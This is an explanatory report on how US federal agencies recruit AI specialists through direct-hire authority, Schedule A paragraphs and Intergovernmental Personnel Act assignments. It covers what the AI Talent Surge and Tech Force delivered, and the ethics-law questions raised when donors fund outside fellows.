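# How the US Government Brings In AI Experts Through IPA Assignments, Direct Hire and Schedule A

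## How do direct hire, Schedule A and IPA assignments work?

The US government fills most of its civilian jobs through the competitive service, in which agencies announce vacancies openly, rate and rank applicants, and give preference to veterans. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets the hiring rules for most federal agencies. AI specialists are hard to recruit this way because private companies also want them and can pay more. Agencies have three main alternatives to the ordinary procedure. Direct-hire authority is OPM's permission to fill competitive-service jobs without rating and ranking applicants or applying veterans' preference. Schedule A is a list of appointment types in the excepted service, the federal jobs that law or OPM exempts from the competitive process. Under an Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignment, someone works temporarily at a federal agency while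 remaining employed by a university, an eligible nonprofit, or a state, local or tribal government.

Direct hire, Schedule A and IPA assignments all predate the current demand for AI staff. They became important to AI hiring after October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI and began a recruitment drive called the AI Talent Surge. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Most of the hiring arrangements remained in place, but one probably ended.

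### The ordinary competitive process

An agency with a vacancy posts an announcement on USAJOBS, the government's jobs site. Its human resources staff discard applicants who lack the minimum qualifications, then score the rest or sort them into quality categories. Under veterans' preference, eligible veterans get extra points or go ahead of non-veterans in the same category. The hiring manager receives a list of the best-placed candidates, interviews some and chooses. A manager who wants to pass over a veteran for a lower-placed non-veteran needs approval.

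After selecting a candidate, the agency checks the person's background and suitability for federal work. Some jobs also require a security clearance. A new permanent employee then serves a one-year probationary period and, according to OPM, needs three years of continuous service to reach full career status.

All this takes an average of 87 days across the whole government, according to *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, a post by OPM's chief information officer, Starr, promoting the use of AI in recruitment. OPM's target is 80 days. The figure dates from around 28 August 2026, when *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (Robles, 2026) reported on the accompanying memo. A specialist job may take longer. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*, an analysis from early 2026, gives a rougher estimate of about 100 days for competitive-service hiring.

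According to the same analysis, security clearances for ordinary new hires take two to six months, sometimes longer. None of the three routes exempts anyone from needing a clearance, so for an AI job in national security, the clearance alone can take longer than the average federal hiring process. Agencies can grant an interim clearance, which lets the person start work before the final decision, but the Institute found that they use these unevenly.

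### Direct hire

Direct hire falls under 5 U.S.C. 3304, the federal law on competitive examinations. Agencies can therefore use it only for competitive-service jobs, not for the excepted service or the Senior Executive Service, the government's top tier of career managers. OPM must first find a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need. It can do this when an agency requests it and supplies documentary evidence, or on its own initiative for the whole government.

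OPM took the second course for AI. In a memo of 29 December 2023, two months after Biden's order, it declared a critical hiring need for AI-related work and authorised direct hire nationwide in four job series (the government's codes for occupations). The authority covers grades GS-9 to GS-15 on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, which has 15 grades. The four series did not include data scientists and operations researchers because OPM's 2018 authority for scientific and technical jobs already covered them. OPM amended that earlier authority in September 2024. Its reference page, *Direct Hire Authority*, lists both authorities.

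| Job | Series | Grades | Direct-hire authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology specialist | GS-2210 | 9–15 | AI, December 2023 |
| Computer scientist (AI) | GS-1550 | 9–15 | AI, December 2023 |
| Computer engineer (AI) | GS-0854 | 9–15 | AI, December 2023 |
| Management and program analyst | GS-0343 | 9–15 | AI, December 2023 |
| Data scientist | GS-1560 | 11–15 | Science and technology, 2018 |
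| Operations researcher | GS-1515 | 11–15 | Science and technology, 2018 |

*Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), a progress report to the president from the White House's AI and Tech Talent Task Force, describes the two grants as a single one, covering all six occupations and made in response to the order. The distinction matters for lower-grade hires, because an agency can use these authorities to hire a computer scientist at GS-9 but a data scientist only from GS-11.

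Management and program analyst differs from the other job titles. It covers a lot of ordinary office work, and OPM requires that the AI work involve designing and developing systems that use machine learning and call for the technical skills in OPM's list of AI competencies. On a plain reading, that excludes someone who writes AI policy but does not build anything.

What does an agency get to skip? Under direct hire it does not have to rate and rank applicants, apply veterans' preference, or follow the "rule of three", the traditional limit on a manager's choice to the three top-placed candidates. It still has to do a fair amount:

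- It must give public notice by posting the vacancy on USAJOBS.
- It must follow the priority procedures for federal employees who have lost their jobs.
- It must confirm that the person meets the job's qualification standards and the requirements on citizenship and suitability, and it must complete the background checks.

Because direct hire removes ranking, an agency may appoint any qualified applicant. Veterans can still apply but get no advantage; OPM says they "should be selected as they are found", like anyone else. Hiring can therefore move quickly once a suitable application arrives, but the agency must announce the job publicly before a manager can appoint an expert they already have in mind.

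Agencies can use direct hire for both permanent and temporary appointments. They can also use it to move someone from a temporary or excepted-service job into a permanent one, provided they have given public notice and the person qualifies. This is one of the more practical ways for people who enter government on a time-limited route to stay. New appointees normally serve a one-year probation, less any credit for earlier federal service.

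The direct-hire authority for AI staff survived the revocation of EO 14110, the order that prompted it. As of August 2026, OPM's page still described the authority as supporting that order and listed it as running until 31 December 2028 or until OPM ends it. The authorities for data scientists and operations researchers had the same end date. In December 2025, OPM associate director Hinton (2025) reminded agencies in *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence* that they could hire AI staff directly. The authority probably outlasted the order because its legal basis is the civil service statute and OPM's own finding of need rather than the order.

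The government has created a new excepted-service category, Schedule Policy/Career, for career jobs that influence policy. In summer 2026 OPM issued guidance on how direct hire, a competitive-service tool, relates to jobs moved into that category. Hiring for an AI job in the category may not follow the procedure described above.

### Schedule A

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Excepted Service* (2023) reserves Schedule A for jobs for which it is "impracticable to examine" applicants and which are not confidential or policy-determining. Schedule A is a collection of hiring authorities, though people speak of it as one. Each is a lettered paragraph of 5 CFR 213.3102 with its own purpose and time limit. The Revolving Door Project (2021), a campaign group that wanted the incoming Biden administration to restaff agencies quickly, pointed out that Schedule A includes separate provisions for lawyers,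 some doctors and postdoctoral researchers, and that no statute caps the number of appointees. Three of the provisions come up in discussions of AI hiring, and confusing them leads to mistakes.

**Paragraph (u)** is for people with intellectual disabilities, severe physical disabilities or psychiatric disabilities. On federal careers pages, "Schedule A" commonly means this paragraph. It has no special connection with AI, but an AI specialist with a qualifying disability can use it for any suitable job. The IRS's *Employment in the Excepted Service* sets out a two-year trial period for the appointee. The agency may then convert the job to a permanent one in the competitive service without a new competition.

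**Paragraph (i)(3)** is a catch-all for temporary or part-time posts where OPM decides that ordinary examining will not work. In the December 2023 memo, OPM opened it to agencies, alongside direct hire, for temporary staff to help carry out Biden's order. Appointments could last one year and be extended once for another year. OPM expressly excluded technical AI jobs. It intended the Schedule A authority for people who supported the technical work, and agencies were to use direct hire for engineers and computer scientists.

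That is hard to reconcile with the April 2024 progress report, in which the AI and Tech Talent Task Force described excepted-service appointments of up to four years for "critical AI missions". The Task Force gave no reason for the longer period. Paragraph (r), the fellowship provision, has a four-year limit, so Task Force staff may have merged the two provisions, but this is a guess. Where the two documents differ, the memo is more reliable, because it granted the authority and the report only summarised it. That November, OPM (2024) referred to "temporary positions under certain Schedule A appointments", which is closer to the memo.

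Agencies can probably no longer use the 2023 permission. It was meant only to implement an order that no longer exists, and Hinton's December 2025 reminder to agencies covered direct hire for AI jobs but did not mention it. Paragraph (i) itself remains in the regulations. For example, agencies can use the neighbouring provision, (i)(2), to bring in anyone able to do the work for up to 60 days in an emergency.

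**Paragraph (r)** now matters most for AI hiring. It covers fellowships and similar programmes that draw on a limited pool of applicants, and also exchanges that bring experienced practitioners into government from the private sector. Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to bring technologists into agencies for terms of up to two years, uses this authority. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026) allows appointments of up to two years, which the department can extend to four in total if the work justifies it.

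In principle, an agency can hire very quickly under paragraph (r) because it need not advertise the job publicly. In practice, much of the competitive process remains. Under Commerce's rules, OPM advertises Tech Force jobs on USAJOBS, puts applicants through a technical test, a résumé review and interviews, and then sorts them into categories with veterans' preference applied. The law requires that preference. *Flexible Hiring Resources for Federal Managers*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit that also places experts in agencies, says the same about paragraph (r) generally.

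The Truman Foundation's *Hiring Authority*, written for agencies that host its scholars, explains that service under paragraph (r) gives no right to further federal employment and that an agency cannot convert a fellow to another appointment without competition. A fellow who wants to stay has to apply for a job as an outsider would, or find an agency willing to use direct hire. The Institute for Law & AI has proposed that the White House grant Tech Force fellows "non-competitive eligibility", which lets former Peace Corps volunteers, among others, take competitive-service jobs without competing against the public.

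Agencies have limits on how many full-time staff they can employ, and fellows hired under paragraph (r) ordinarily count towards them. Commerce's rules exempt Tech Force fellows from the limit as far as OPM allows, which removes one reason for a manager to prefer a permanent hire.

### IPA assignments

In an IPA assignment, unlike the other routes, the expert usually stays with their existing employer. The law is 5 U.S.C. 3371–3376, and OPM's detailed rules are in 5 CFR part 334. Congress passed the Intergovernmental Personnel Act in 1970 to strengthen state and local governments, which were growing fast and running many new federal programmes. Federal experts went out to advise them. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that within about five years, federal agencies had also begun using the Act to bring in outsiders, because their own responsibilities were growing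 faster than their ability to hire.

Federal agencies can arrange IPA assignments with state, local and tribal governments, universities and colleges, federally funded research and development centres, and certain other nonprofits. Private companies are not eligible, so an engineer at a commercial AI laboratory cannot come on an IPA assignment. A nonprofit other than a university needs certification from a federal agency. To get it, the nonprofit submits its articles of incorporation, bylaws, proof of nonprofit status and evidence that its activities relate to the public management concerns of governments or universities. Other agencies can then accept that certification or ask to see the documents.

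The individual has to qualify too, by having worked in a career position at the home organisation for at least 90 days. The home organisation is the employer they come from and are expected to return to. Student research assistants, teaching assistants and people in similar temporary jobs do not qualify. The rule makes it harder for an organisation to hire someone just to lend them to the government right away, although 90 days is not a long time.

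An IPA assignment can last up to two years, and the agency head can extend it by up to two more if the home organisation agrees. It can be full-time, part-time or intermittent. A professor can therefore advise an agency one day a week during term, which would be awkward under direct hire or Schedule A.

An IPA assignment is either a detail or an appointment. On a detail, the expert works at the agency but stays on the home organisation's payroll. On an appointment, the expert goes on leave from the home organisation and takes a temporary federal job at federal pay. Details seem to be the normal choice. *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that none of the agencies it studied had used appointments. These were the Department of Energy, NASA, the General Services Administration and parts of the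 Defense Department. Pay is probably part of the reason, because someone on detail can keep a salary well above what the government would offer.

Agencies do not need OPM's approval to make an IPA assignment. The agency and the home organisation sign a written agreement, often on a standard form, that sets out the job, its goals, how long it lasts, who supervises the expert, how federal conflict-of-interest law applies, and how the two sides will share the cost. The agency can pay all, part or none of the cost. OPM advises that the side that benefits more should pay more, with exceptions where an organisation cannot afford its share. If the agency pays nothing, the salary comes from the home organisation or from an outside funder such as a foundation, and most of the controversy over IPA assignments stems from this possibility.

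Use of IPA assignments varies widely by agency. In the agencies GAO reviewed, incoming assignees made up less than 1 per cent of the civilian workforce in every year from 2016 to 2020. At the National Science Foundation, which has long relied on visiting academics, Cui and colleagues put assignees at nearly one in eight full-time-equivalent positions in 2022. They also found assignees in senior posts, including the White House's national AI director under Biden. There is no reliable government-wide total because, GAO found, OPM's data on assignments were incomplete. OPM disagreed with GAO's recommendation to fix this.

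The revocation of EO 14110 made no difference to IPA assignments, which rest on the 1970 statute. Nor did it affect paragraph (r).

### The three routes compared

The Schedule A column below covers paragraph (r), the fellowship provision, because that is the one agencies now use to bring in technical AI staff.

| | Direct hire | Schedule A, paragraph (r) | IPA assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is eligible** | Any qualified applicant for a job in a listed series and grade | People selected for a fellowship or exchange programme | Career staff of a university, eligible nonprofit, research centre, or state, local or tribal government, after 90 days there |
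| **Duration** | Permanent, or temporary if the agency prefers | Four years at most; Tech Force terms start at up to two | Up to two years, plus up to two more |
| **Who pays** | The agency | The agency, in Tech Force | The agency, the home organisation or both, sometimes with an outside funder |
| **Veterans' preference** | Does not apply | Applies | Does not apply |
| **Route to a permanent job** | The appointment can itself be permanent | No conversion; the fellow must compete or be hired directly | No conversion; the expert is expected to return home |
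| **Status in late 2026** | AI authority listed until 31 December 2028, unless OPM ends it sooner | In force | In force |

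## What did these routes deliver in the AI Talent Surge and after it?

The AI Talent Surge brought roughly 250 people into federal AI work in its first year. According to former officials, most had left by April 2025. Tech Force, which the Trump administration launched in December 2025, had about 500 technologists at work by November 2026, half the target for its first cohort. Officials mostly counted recruits by programme, so it is much harder to tell how many people came in through direct hire, Schedule A or IPA assignments.

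### The surge in numbers

The most detailed figures cover the surge's first five months, from 30 October 2023, when Biden signed the order, to 31 March 2024. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force counted at least 172 people hired into "AI and AI-enabling" roles in that time. Agencies recruited most of them directly, and three government-wide programmes supplied the others. The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme places senior technologists in agencies as advisers for a year. The US Digital Service, a unit of the Executive Office of the President, employed experienced engineers and designers to improve public services. The US Digital Corps is a two-year fellowship for people early in their careers, designed to lead to a permanent federal job.

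| Recruited by | Hired, Oct 2023–Mar 2024 | Planned, Apr–Aug 2024 | Planned, Sept 2024–Sept 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies (excluding Defense) | 150+ | No figure | 500+ |
| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 21 | 13 | Undecided |
| US Digital Service | 1 | 7 | Undecided |
| US Digital Corps | 0 | 52 | Undecided |
| **Total** | **172+** | **72+** | **500+** |

The agencies reported their own numbers, and the label "AI and AI-enabling" covers product managers, privacy lawyers and technical recruiters as well as people who build and test models. The Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps expected to hire 86 people under that label in 2024, only 35 of them as AI specialists. The Task Force gave no such breakdown for the agencies, so the number of AI specialists among the 172 is unknown.

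A lack of interest did not hold hiring back. In the month after the order, AI applications to the government's tech programmes rose by an average of 288 per cent. From January to March 2024, applications for AI and AI-enabling roles were about double those in similar periods of the previous two years. The Digital Service alone attracted 507 applicants with relevant skills, though some were surely unsuitable, and the table lists one AI hire there by the end of March.

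Outside the Defense Department, agencies planned to hire more than 500 more people by the end of September 2025, and reported that they needed over 350 more to meet current demand. The Defense Department planned for over 2,500 AI and AI-enabling staff by fiscal year 2024 and over 9,000 by fiscal year 2025. The Task Force left the Defense Department's figures out of its totals.

By July 2024 the White House had counted more than 200 hires. The Institute for Law & AI puts the total at around 250 for the year to October 2024. That is close to the sum of the March total and the three programmes' summer plans, so agencies can have made few other hires unless the programmes fell short. The total therefore either left out the Defense Department or included far fewer people than the department had planned to hire. The plan for 500 more hires had eight months left when Trump revoked the order in January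 2025.

New staff did not always have the resources they needed. The Task Force surveyed 161 federal employees at 36 agencies, and about half said they lacked the data, software or computing power to build, test or audit AI.

### How much each route contributed

The only figure the Task Force gave for direct hire was that about 30 per cent of AI and AI-enabling job announcements since the order had used it. The share of recruits hired this way may differ, because one announcement can fill dozens of jobs or none. Agencies were not necessarily neglecting the authority in the other 70 per cent, because some of the jobs, such as those for lawyers and economists, fell outside the occupations that OPM had approved for AI direct hire.

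The AI Corps at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was the Task Force's main example of direct hire. DHS wanted fifty AI technologists for projects in air travel, border security, cyber defence and the fight against child sexual exploitation. Direct hire let it make offers to qualified applicants in any order, which suits an agency that needs many people with similar skills at once. DHS could in principle have filled much of the Corps from one announcement, so the number of announcements is a poor guide to the number of hires. The Task Force called the launch one of the most successful uses of direct hire, but in April 2024 the fifty posts were still a target.

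There is no comparable figure for Schedule A. OPM restricted its 2023 permission to temporary staff in supporting roles, so agencies probably hired few or no engineers and computer scientists under it.

The Task Force gave no number for IPA assignments either. It described them as "excellent, but underutilized" and suggested that the president call on agencies and outside institutions to expand and fund them. Some experts may have joined on IPA assignments during the surge without appearing in the totals, because people on detail stay on their home organisation's payroll and an agency might not count them as hires.

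### IPA assignments outside the surge

Agencies were making little use of IPA assignments well before the surge. For its 2022 study, GAO chose four agencies that its background research suggested might use them often. Assignees made up less than 1 per cent of civilian staff even at those four, so the share at a typical agency is probably lower. GAO also interviewed officials and examined 53 assignment agreements, which it did not treat as representative.

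The officials GAO interviewed had used the assignments to bring in leading scientists and professors to run complex technical projects. They found the assignments flexible, easy to administer and cheaper than other ways of getting the same expertise.

The rules partly explain why there were so few IPA assignments. Agencies cannot take people from private companies, the home organisation has to agree to release someone temporarily, and the two sides have to negotiate who pays. Many managers may also not know that the option exists. At a 2010 OPM forum on using IPA assignments to relieve a shortage of nurses, participants recommended that OPM publicise the programme to agencies and give them incentives to use it.

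Uncertainty about an assignee's powers may also discourage managers from using IPA assignments. OPM's written guidance allowed assignees to supervise federal employees but did not fully explain which supervisory duties, such as managing performance, they could carry out. OPM accepted GAO's recommendation to clarify the guidance.

The gaps in OPM's data make it hard to say whether use has grown since. Agencies can lose track too. In 2020, the Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general found that the agency could not accurately say how many people it had on IPA assignments at any given time.

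The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main exception, with assignees making up 12.3 per cent of its staff in 2022. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, is another well-known user. Both agencies pay outsiders to do research and need staff who know the current state of a field, so scientists who come for a few years and then return to a university suit them well. The arrangement is less useful to a department that needs someone to maintain an AI system for a decade. The benefits are not well measured even at NSF, which by May 2021 had not fully carried out GAO's 2018 recommendation to evaluate what assignees contributed to its results.

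### What happened to the surge's recruits

*Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025), published in *TIME* in April 2025, cited several former officials as saying that the new administration had quickly forced out most of the surge's more than 200 recruits. The article's only figure for those who remained came from Angelica Quirarte, who had helped hire about 250 AI experts from early 2024. She estimated that about 10 per cent, or some 25 people, were still in government. The White House and its budget office did not respond to Bennett's requests for comment.

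Quirarte's figure is an estimate she made after resigning from government 23 days into the new administration. But the former officials' account of how the losses happened makes the general picture more believable. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency dismissed hundreds of recent technology hires in a wider purge of people on probation or fixed terms. Others lost their jobs when Musk's team took over the US Digital Service and closed 18F, a technology office at the General Services Administration (GSA).

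New recruits were the easiest to dismiss. Before dismissing a permanent employee who has completed probation, an agency has to follow a formal procedure, and the employee can usually appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent federal body. During probation, the agency follows a much simpler procedure and the employee has few grounds for appeal. In the excepted service, people without veterans' preference generally wait two years for full appeal rights. When a fixed term runs out, the agency can simply let the person go.

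A surge recruit who was new to government and took a permanent job after about February 2024 was still on probation when the mass dismissals began a year later. None of the surge's excepted-service recruits could have completed two years by then, unless they had earlier federal service. In its first year, a permanent job obtained through direct hire was therefore not much safer than a fellowship. An expert on an IPA detail was more secure in one respect, because they would normally still have a job at their home organisation if the agency ended the assignment.

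Digital Corps fellows appear to have stayed longer. Robles (2026) reports in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* that the Corps' largest class so far graduated in July 2026. The fellowship lasts two years and had taken in no new class since Trump returned to office, so these fellows almost certainly joined in 2024, during the surge. Many of that year's fellows were due to work on AI. If a good number of them were in the graduating class, Quirarte's estimate of 10 per cent was too low, at least for people recruited through the Corps.

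The departures may also have made later recruitment harder. Deirdre Mulligan, who ran the White House's national AI office under Biden, told Bennett that many people would now think twice about working for the government. Students also had reason to hesitate. According to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (2026), many recipients of Scholarship for Service, which pays for a degree in return for government cybersecurity work, said in 2025 that agencies had withdrawn their job offers. Yet in April 2025 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, told agencies to concentrate on recruiting people who had designed and deployed AI systems.

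### Tech Force

By the time OPM launched Tech Force in December 2025, the administration had pushed almost 20,000 technology workers out of government, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). Kupor wanted 1,000 recruits, potentially by the end of March 2026, which was about four times as many as the surge had brought in over a year.

OPM puts applicants who pass its tests and interviews on lists that every participating agency can use. An agency appoints people from the lists under paragraph (r) of Schedule A and pays them from its own budget. Under the Department of Commerce's rules, partner companies can also nominate employees, who receive links to job announcements that do not appear in a public search of USAJOBS. The partner companies, about 40 by May 2026, also provide training and can lend experienced managers, who take leave from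 their employers.

Tech Force pays unusually well for early-career government work. Most fellows enter at GS-14, near the top of the main pay scale, and earn between $150,000 and $200,000. The Digital Corps starts its fellows at GS-9, which pays $86,000 in Washington. One person familiar with Tech Force told Nextgov/FCW that its applicants lacked the experience normally expected at GS-14, and was unsure how their new colleagues would react.

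Tech Force missed its March date by a wide margin. On 27 May its director, Kevin Hennecken, said that about 200 people had been hired but only about 10 had started work. FedScoop (2026) reported that he expected more than 100 to have started by June and wanted 300 to 500 by the end of the summer. About 60 had started by June. In August OPM said that about 300 people had been hired in total but did not say how many had started.

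The latest figure is from 17 November 2026, when Kupor said that "just about 500 engineers" were working in agencies. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) compares this with the original goal of 1,000. If agencies keep bringing people in at the average rate since June, they will reach 1,000 in about May 2027, more than a year late.

The totals for Tech Force and the surge measure different things, so they don't show that Tech Force has done twice as well. Tech Force recruits software engineers, data engineers and product managers, and much of their work is modernising old government systems. Only some of them build AI tools.

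### What slowed Tech Force down

Tech Force had far more approved candidates than agencies had hired. On 2 June, in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, Kupor (2026) told agencies that they could choose from three Tech Force lists: 431 software engineers, 271 project managers and 209 data analysts. All 911 had already passed the tests and interviews. He urged agencies to use these lists before advertising similar jobs themselves. He also urged them to work with OPM on whatever was delaying them, such as finding interviewers, classifying the jobs, confirming funding, starting security checks or having enough capacity to bring people in.

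The Institute for Law & AI warned in early 2026 that agencies would struggle to pay for fellows they had not budgeted for, and proposed that Congress fund the programme directly.

Shared lists have a poor record as well. In the Presidential Management Fellows programme, OPM selected finalists and left agencies to hire them. Over the ten years before the programme ended in 2025, on average half the finalists did not get a federal job, according to the Institute. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* identifies two common failures in pooled hiring. In one, agencies do not trust a test that someone else designed, so they screen the candidates again and lose the time they were meant to save. In the other, an agency asks for recruits but no longer needs them when the list arrives. Kupor acknowledged that agencies were not used to hiring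 from central lists.

Agency staff were also confused about the rules. Laid-off federal workers normally get priority for vacancies they are qualified to fill, and many of the technologists who had recently lost their jobs were looking for new ones. Kupor explained that this priority did not apply to Tech Force because of the hiring authority it used. That authority, paragraph (r), does require veterans' preference. Direct hire would have required priority for laid-off workers but not veterans' preference.

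In the summer of 2026, Pete Waterman complained on LinkedIn about veterans' preference, saying Tech Force would not let his team consider other candidates until it had made offers to all the veterans. Waterman runs FedRAMP, the GSA programme that sets security standards for cloud services used by the government. GSA's administrator, Edward Forst, said the agency "categorically and completely" disagreed with him and put him on administrative leave, which proved temporary. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA official says veterans' preference in federal hiring is hampering tech recruiting* (2026) reported both positions.

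Waterman's complaint is plausible, but it does not show that he was offered unqualified people. Commerce's rules apply veterans' preference only after candidates have passed the tests and interviews. Jenny Mattingley of the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service told the news outlet *Government Executive* that she had helped introduce this order in an earlier programme so that everyone under consideration would be qualified. Waterman wanted people who had worked on cloud services in the private sector, and a general test may not identify them. The rule probably made it harder for managers with specialised needs to find the right person, but it is unclear how much it delayed Tech Force as a whole.

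Mattingley put more emphasis on the administration's cuts to human resources staff, who have to understand and apply the rules. Other officials also pointed to the work that follows selection. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that bringing people in took a long time even when Tech Force had found them. Her counterpart at the Department of Housing and Urban Development, Eric Sidle, did not blame OPM and said that agency personnel offices had other priorities to balance. In May, far fewer people were at work than had been hired, which supports the view that much of the delay came after selection.

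When FedScoop asked about the pace in November, an OPM spokesperson said Tech Force was hiring continuously and as quickly as possible, and added, "we are going to hit our goal." The spokesperson gave no new date and did not address onboarding or veterans' preference. Kupor said the programme was going "really well" and that he planned more recruitment drives for individual departments, modelled on one OPM had launched with NASA in March.

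## Who pays outside experts, and what conflicts of interest follow?

Some experts on IPA details are paid by nonprofits that raised the money from foundations and wealthy donors. In 2022 journalists, and soon afterward senators, began asking whether such donors were buying influence over technology policy. Federal ethics law is strict about the finances of experts and their employers, but it mostly doesn't cover the employers' donors. Tech Force raised a separate problem in 2026, because some participants will keep stock in the technology companies they come from.

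### The placement organisations

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) places experts through its Talent Hub. FAS's *People are Policy* describes Impact Fellows as scientists and technologists who work in agencies for short periods alongside career staff. An agency can submit a job and ask FAS to fund all or part of it. FAS also advises managers on using IPA assignments and fellowships under paragraph (r) of Schedule A. Impala's *Federation of American Scientists*, a summary of the group's tax filing, reports that FAS had placed 50 fellows in federal agencies by mid-2023. FAS has both private and federal funding. Its largest federal grant, from the Department of Agriculture, paid for it to run a fellowship on food systems.

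The Horizon Institute for Public Service focuses on AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. It trains fellows part-time for about ten weeks, introduces them to possible hosts (executive agencies, congressional offices and think tanks) and then pays them for one or two years. A notice on the Rutgers careers site lists the White House and the Department of Commerce among past placements. The host directs the fellow's work, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

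Horizon began as a project inside Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The grant-maker spent almost $3 million on the 2022 class of fellows and then helped Horizon become independent, as Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). By then Horizon had other supporters, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund.

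Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave the most, at $11.8 million. The National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $14 million between them. Both manage funds for other donors, so their names don't show whose money it was.

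Horizon also makes grants of its own. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $544,000 to FAS and $240,000 to TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices. A donor's money could therefore pass through two nonprofits before it reaches a fellow.

### From Eric Schmidt to a White House office

In one well-documented case, money passed through intermediaries from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, to Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. Senator Chuck Grassley (2023), an Iowa Republican, described the case in a letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), drawing on Politico's reporting. Schmidt's company, Schmidt Futures, funded the Day One Project, an FAS initiative that placed and paid fellows. Schmidt Futures reportedly could not fund IPA posts directly because it was a limited liability company.

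In August 2021 an OSTP official wrote in an internal email that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Aidinoff, who would join OSTP as a Day One fellow. His fellowship lasted six weeks and ended when he became OSTP's acting chief of staff.

Schmidt Futures was one of more than twenty backers of the Day One Project. The email suggests that officials knew which donor would pay for Aidinoff. If FAS had pooled the donors' money and chosen the fellows itself, no single donor would have had much say over an appointment. The email does not show that Schmidt asked for anything in return, or that Aidinoff did anything for him. Grassley treated FAS fellows as IPA assignees, but he did not ask how FAS met the rule that an assignee must already have worked at the home organisation for 90 days.

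### What federal ethics law covers

Under 18 U.S.C. 209, executive-branch employees may not take pay from anyone except the US government for their government work. Both the payer and the recipient can face fines or prison. An IPA detail is lawful, even though a nonprofit or university pays someone to do a federal job, because Congress specifically allowed agencies and home organisations to share the cost. Cui and colleagues cite advice to this effect from the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees the executive branch's ethics rules.

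That exception does not cover a fellow whom an agency appoints under Schedule A. The fellow is then a federal employee, and a nonprofit that topped up their salary could break the law.

When Cui and colleagues wrote, it was also unclear whether outside pay was constitutional. A federal appeals court had ruled against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau because its funding bypassed Congress's annual appropriations, and similar reasoning might have threatened assignments that a home organisation paid for entirely. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in May 2024, which largely removed the worry.

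The main safeguard against conflicts, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars federal employees from taking a personal and substantial part in a "particular matter" that affects their own finances or those of an organisation that employs them. A particular matter focuses on specific people or organisations, or on an identifiable group of them, such as a contract or a rule for one small industry. Broad policy that affects a large and varied population does not count. An employee with a conflict has to recuse themselves, which means staying out of the matter altogether.

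IPA assignees have to watch for conflicts with their home organisation's finances as well as their own, because it still employs them. Some assignments have produced such conflicts. In 1997 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that a manager who had come from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had directed $40.8 million of procurement, about $11 million of which went to Livermore. Between 2011 and 2014, an assignee ran the policy division of the federal public housing office while serving as deputy director of a nonprofit that represented organisations the division regulated. The housing department's inspector general called this an "inherent conflict of interest".

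Both cases involved the home organisation itself. Section 208 treats an employer's financial interests as the employee's own, but not those of the employer's donors. An FAS fellow would have to stay out of a decision about a grant to FAS, but section 208 would not bar the same fellow from working on a decision about a company in which an FAS donor had invested. A separate federal rule on impartiality may apply, under which an employee should consult an ethics official before taking part if a reasonable person who knew the facts would doubt the employee's impartiality.

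Suppose a nonprofit lends one of its AI policy fellows to the Commerce Department. She owns no shares in AI companies, but the nonprofit's largest donor has a big stake in one.

| Her task | Should she recuse? |
|---|---|
| Advise on a national AI strategy covering many industries | No. This is broad policy, so section 208 does not apply |
| Review a grant application from her own nonprofit | Yes. Her employer stands to gain |
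| Help write testing rules for the few companies that build the largest models | Section 208 does not require it, because neither she nor her employer gains or loses. She should ask an ethics official, since the donor's company is one of the few |
| Assess a bid from the donor's company | Section 208 still does not require it, but an ethics official may well tell her to |
| Work on a contract for an AI company that is discussing a job with her | Yes. Section 208 covers a prospective employer once talks begin |

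If she owned shares in one of the companies herself, she would have to stay out of the work on testing rules, unless her holding was small enough for an exemption. The third and fourth cases are harder because she needs to know who her employer's donors are and what they own. Ordinary financial disclosure would not reveal this, because employees report their own finances. A detailee doing ad hoc project work generally does not have to file a public report.

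### The disputes over donors

Politico reported on Schmidt's ties to OSTP in March 2022. In December it reported that he had helped fund the salaries of more than two dozen Biden administration officials through FAS. Schmidt's reported investments included Google, the AI defence contractor Rebellion Defense and two smaller AI companies. According to Politico, White House officials sometimes viewed FAS and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable. The best answer to this concern is that Schmidt was one of many backers and that the law allows outside pay.

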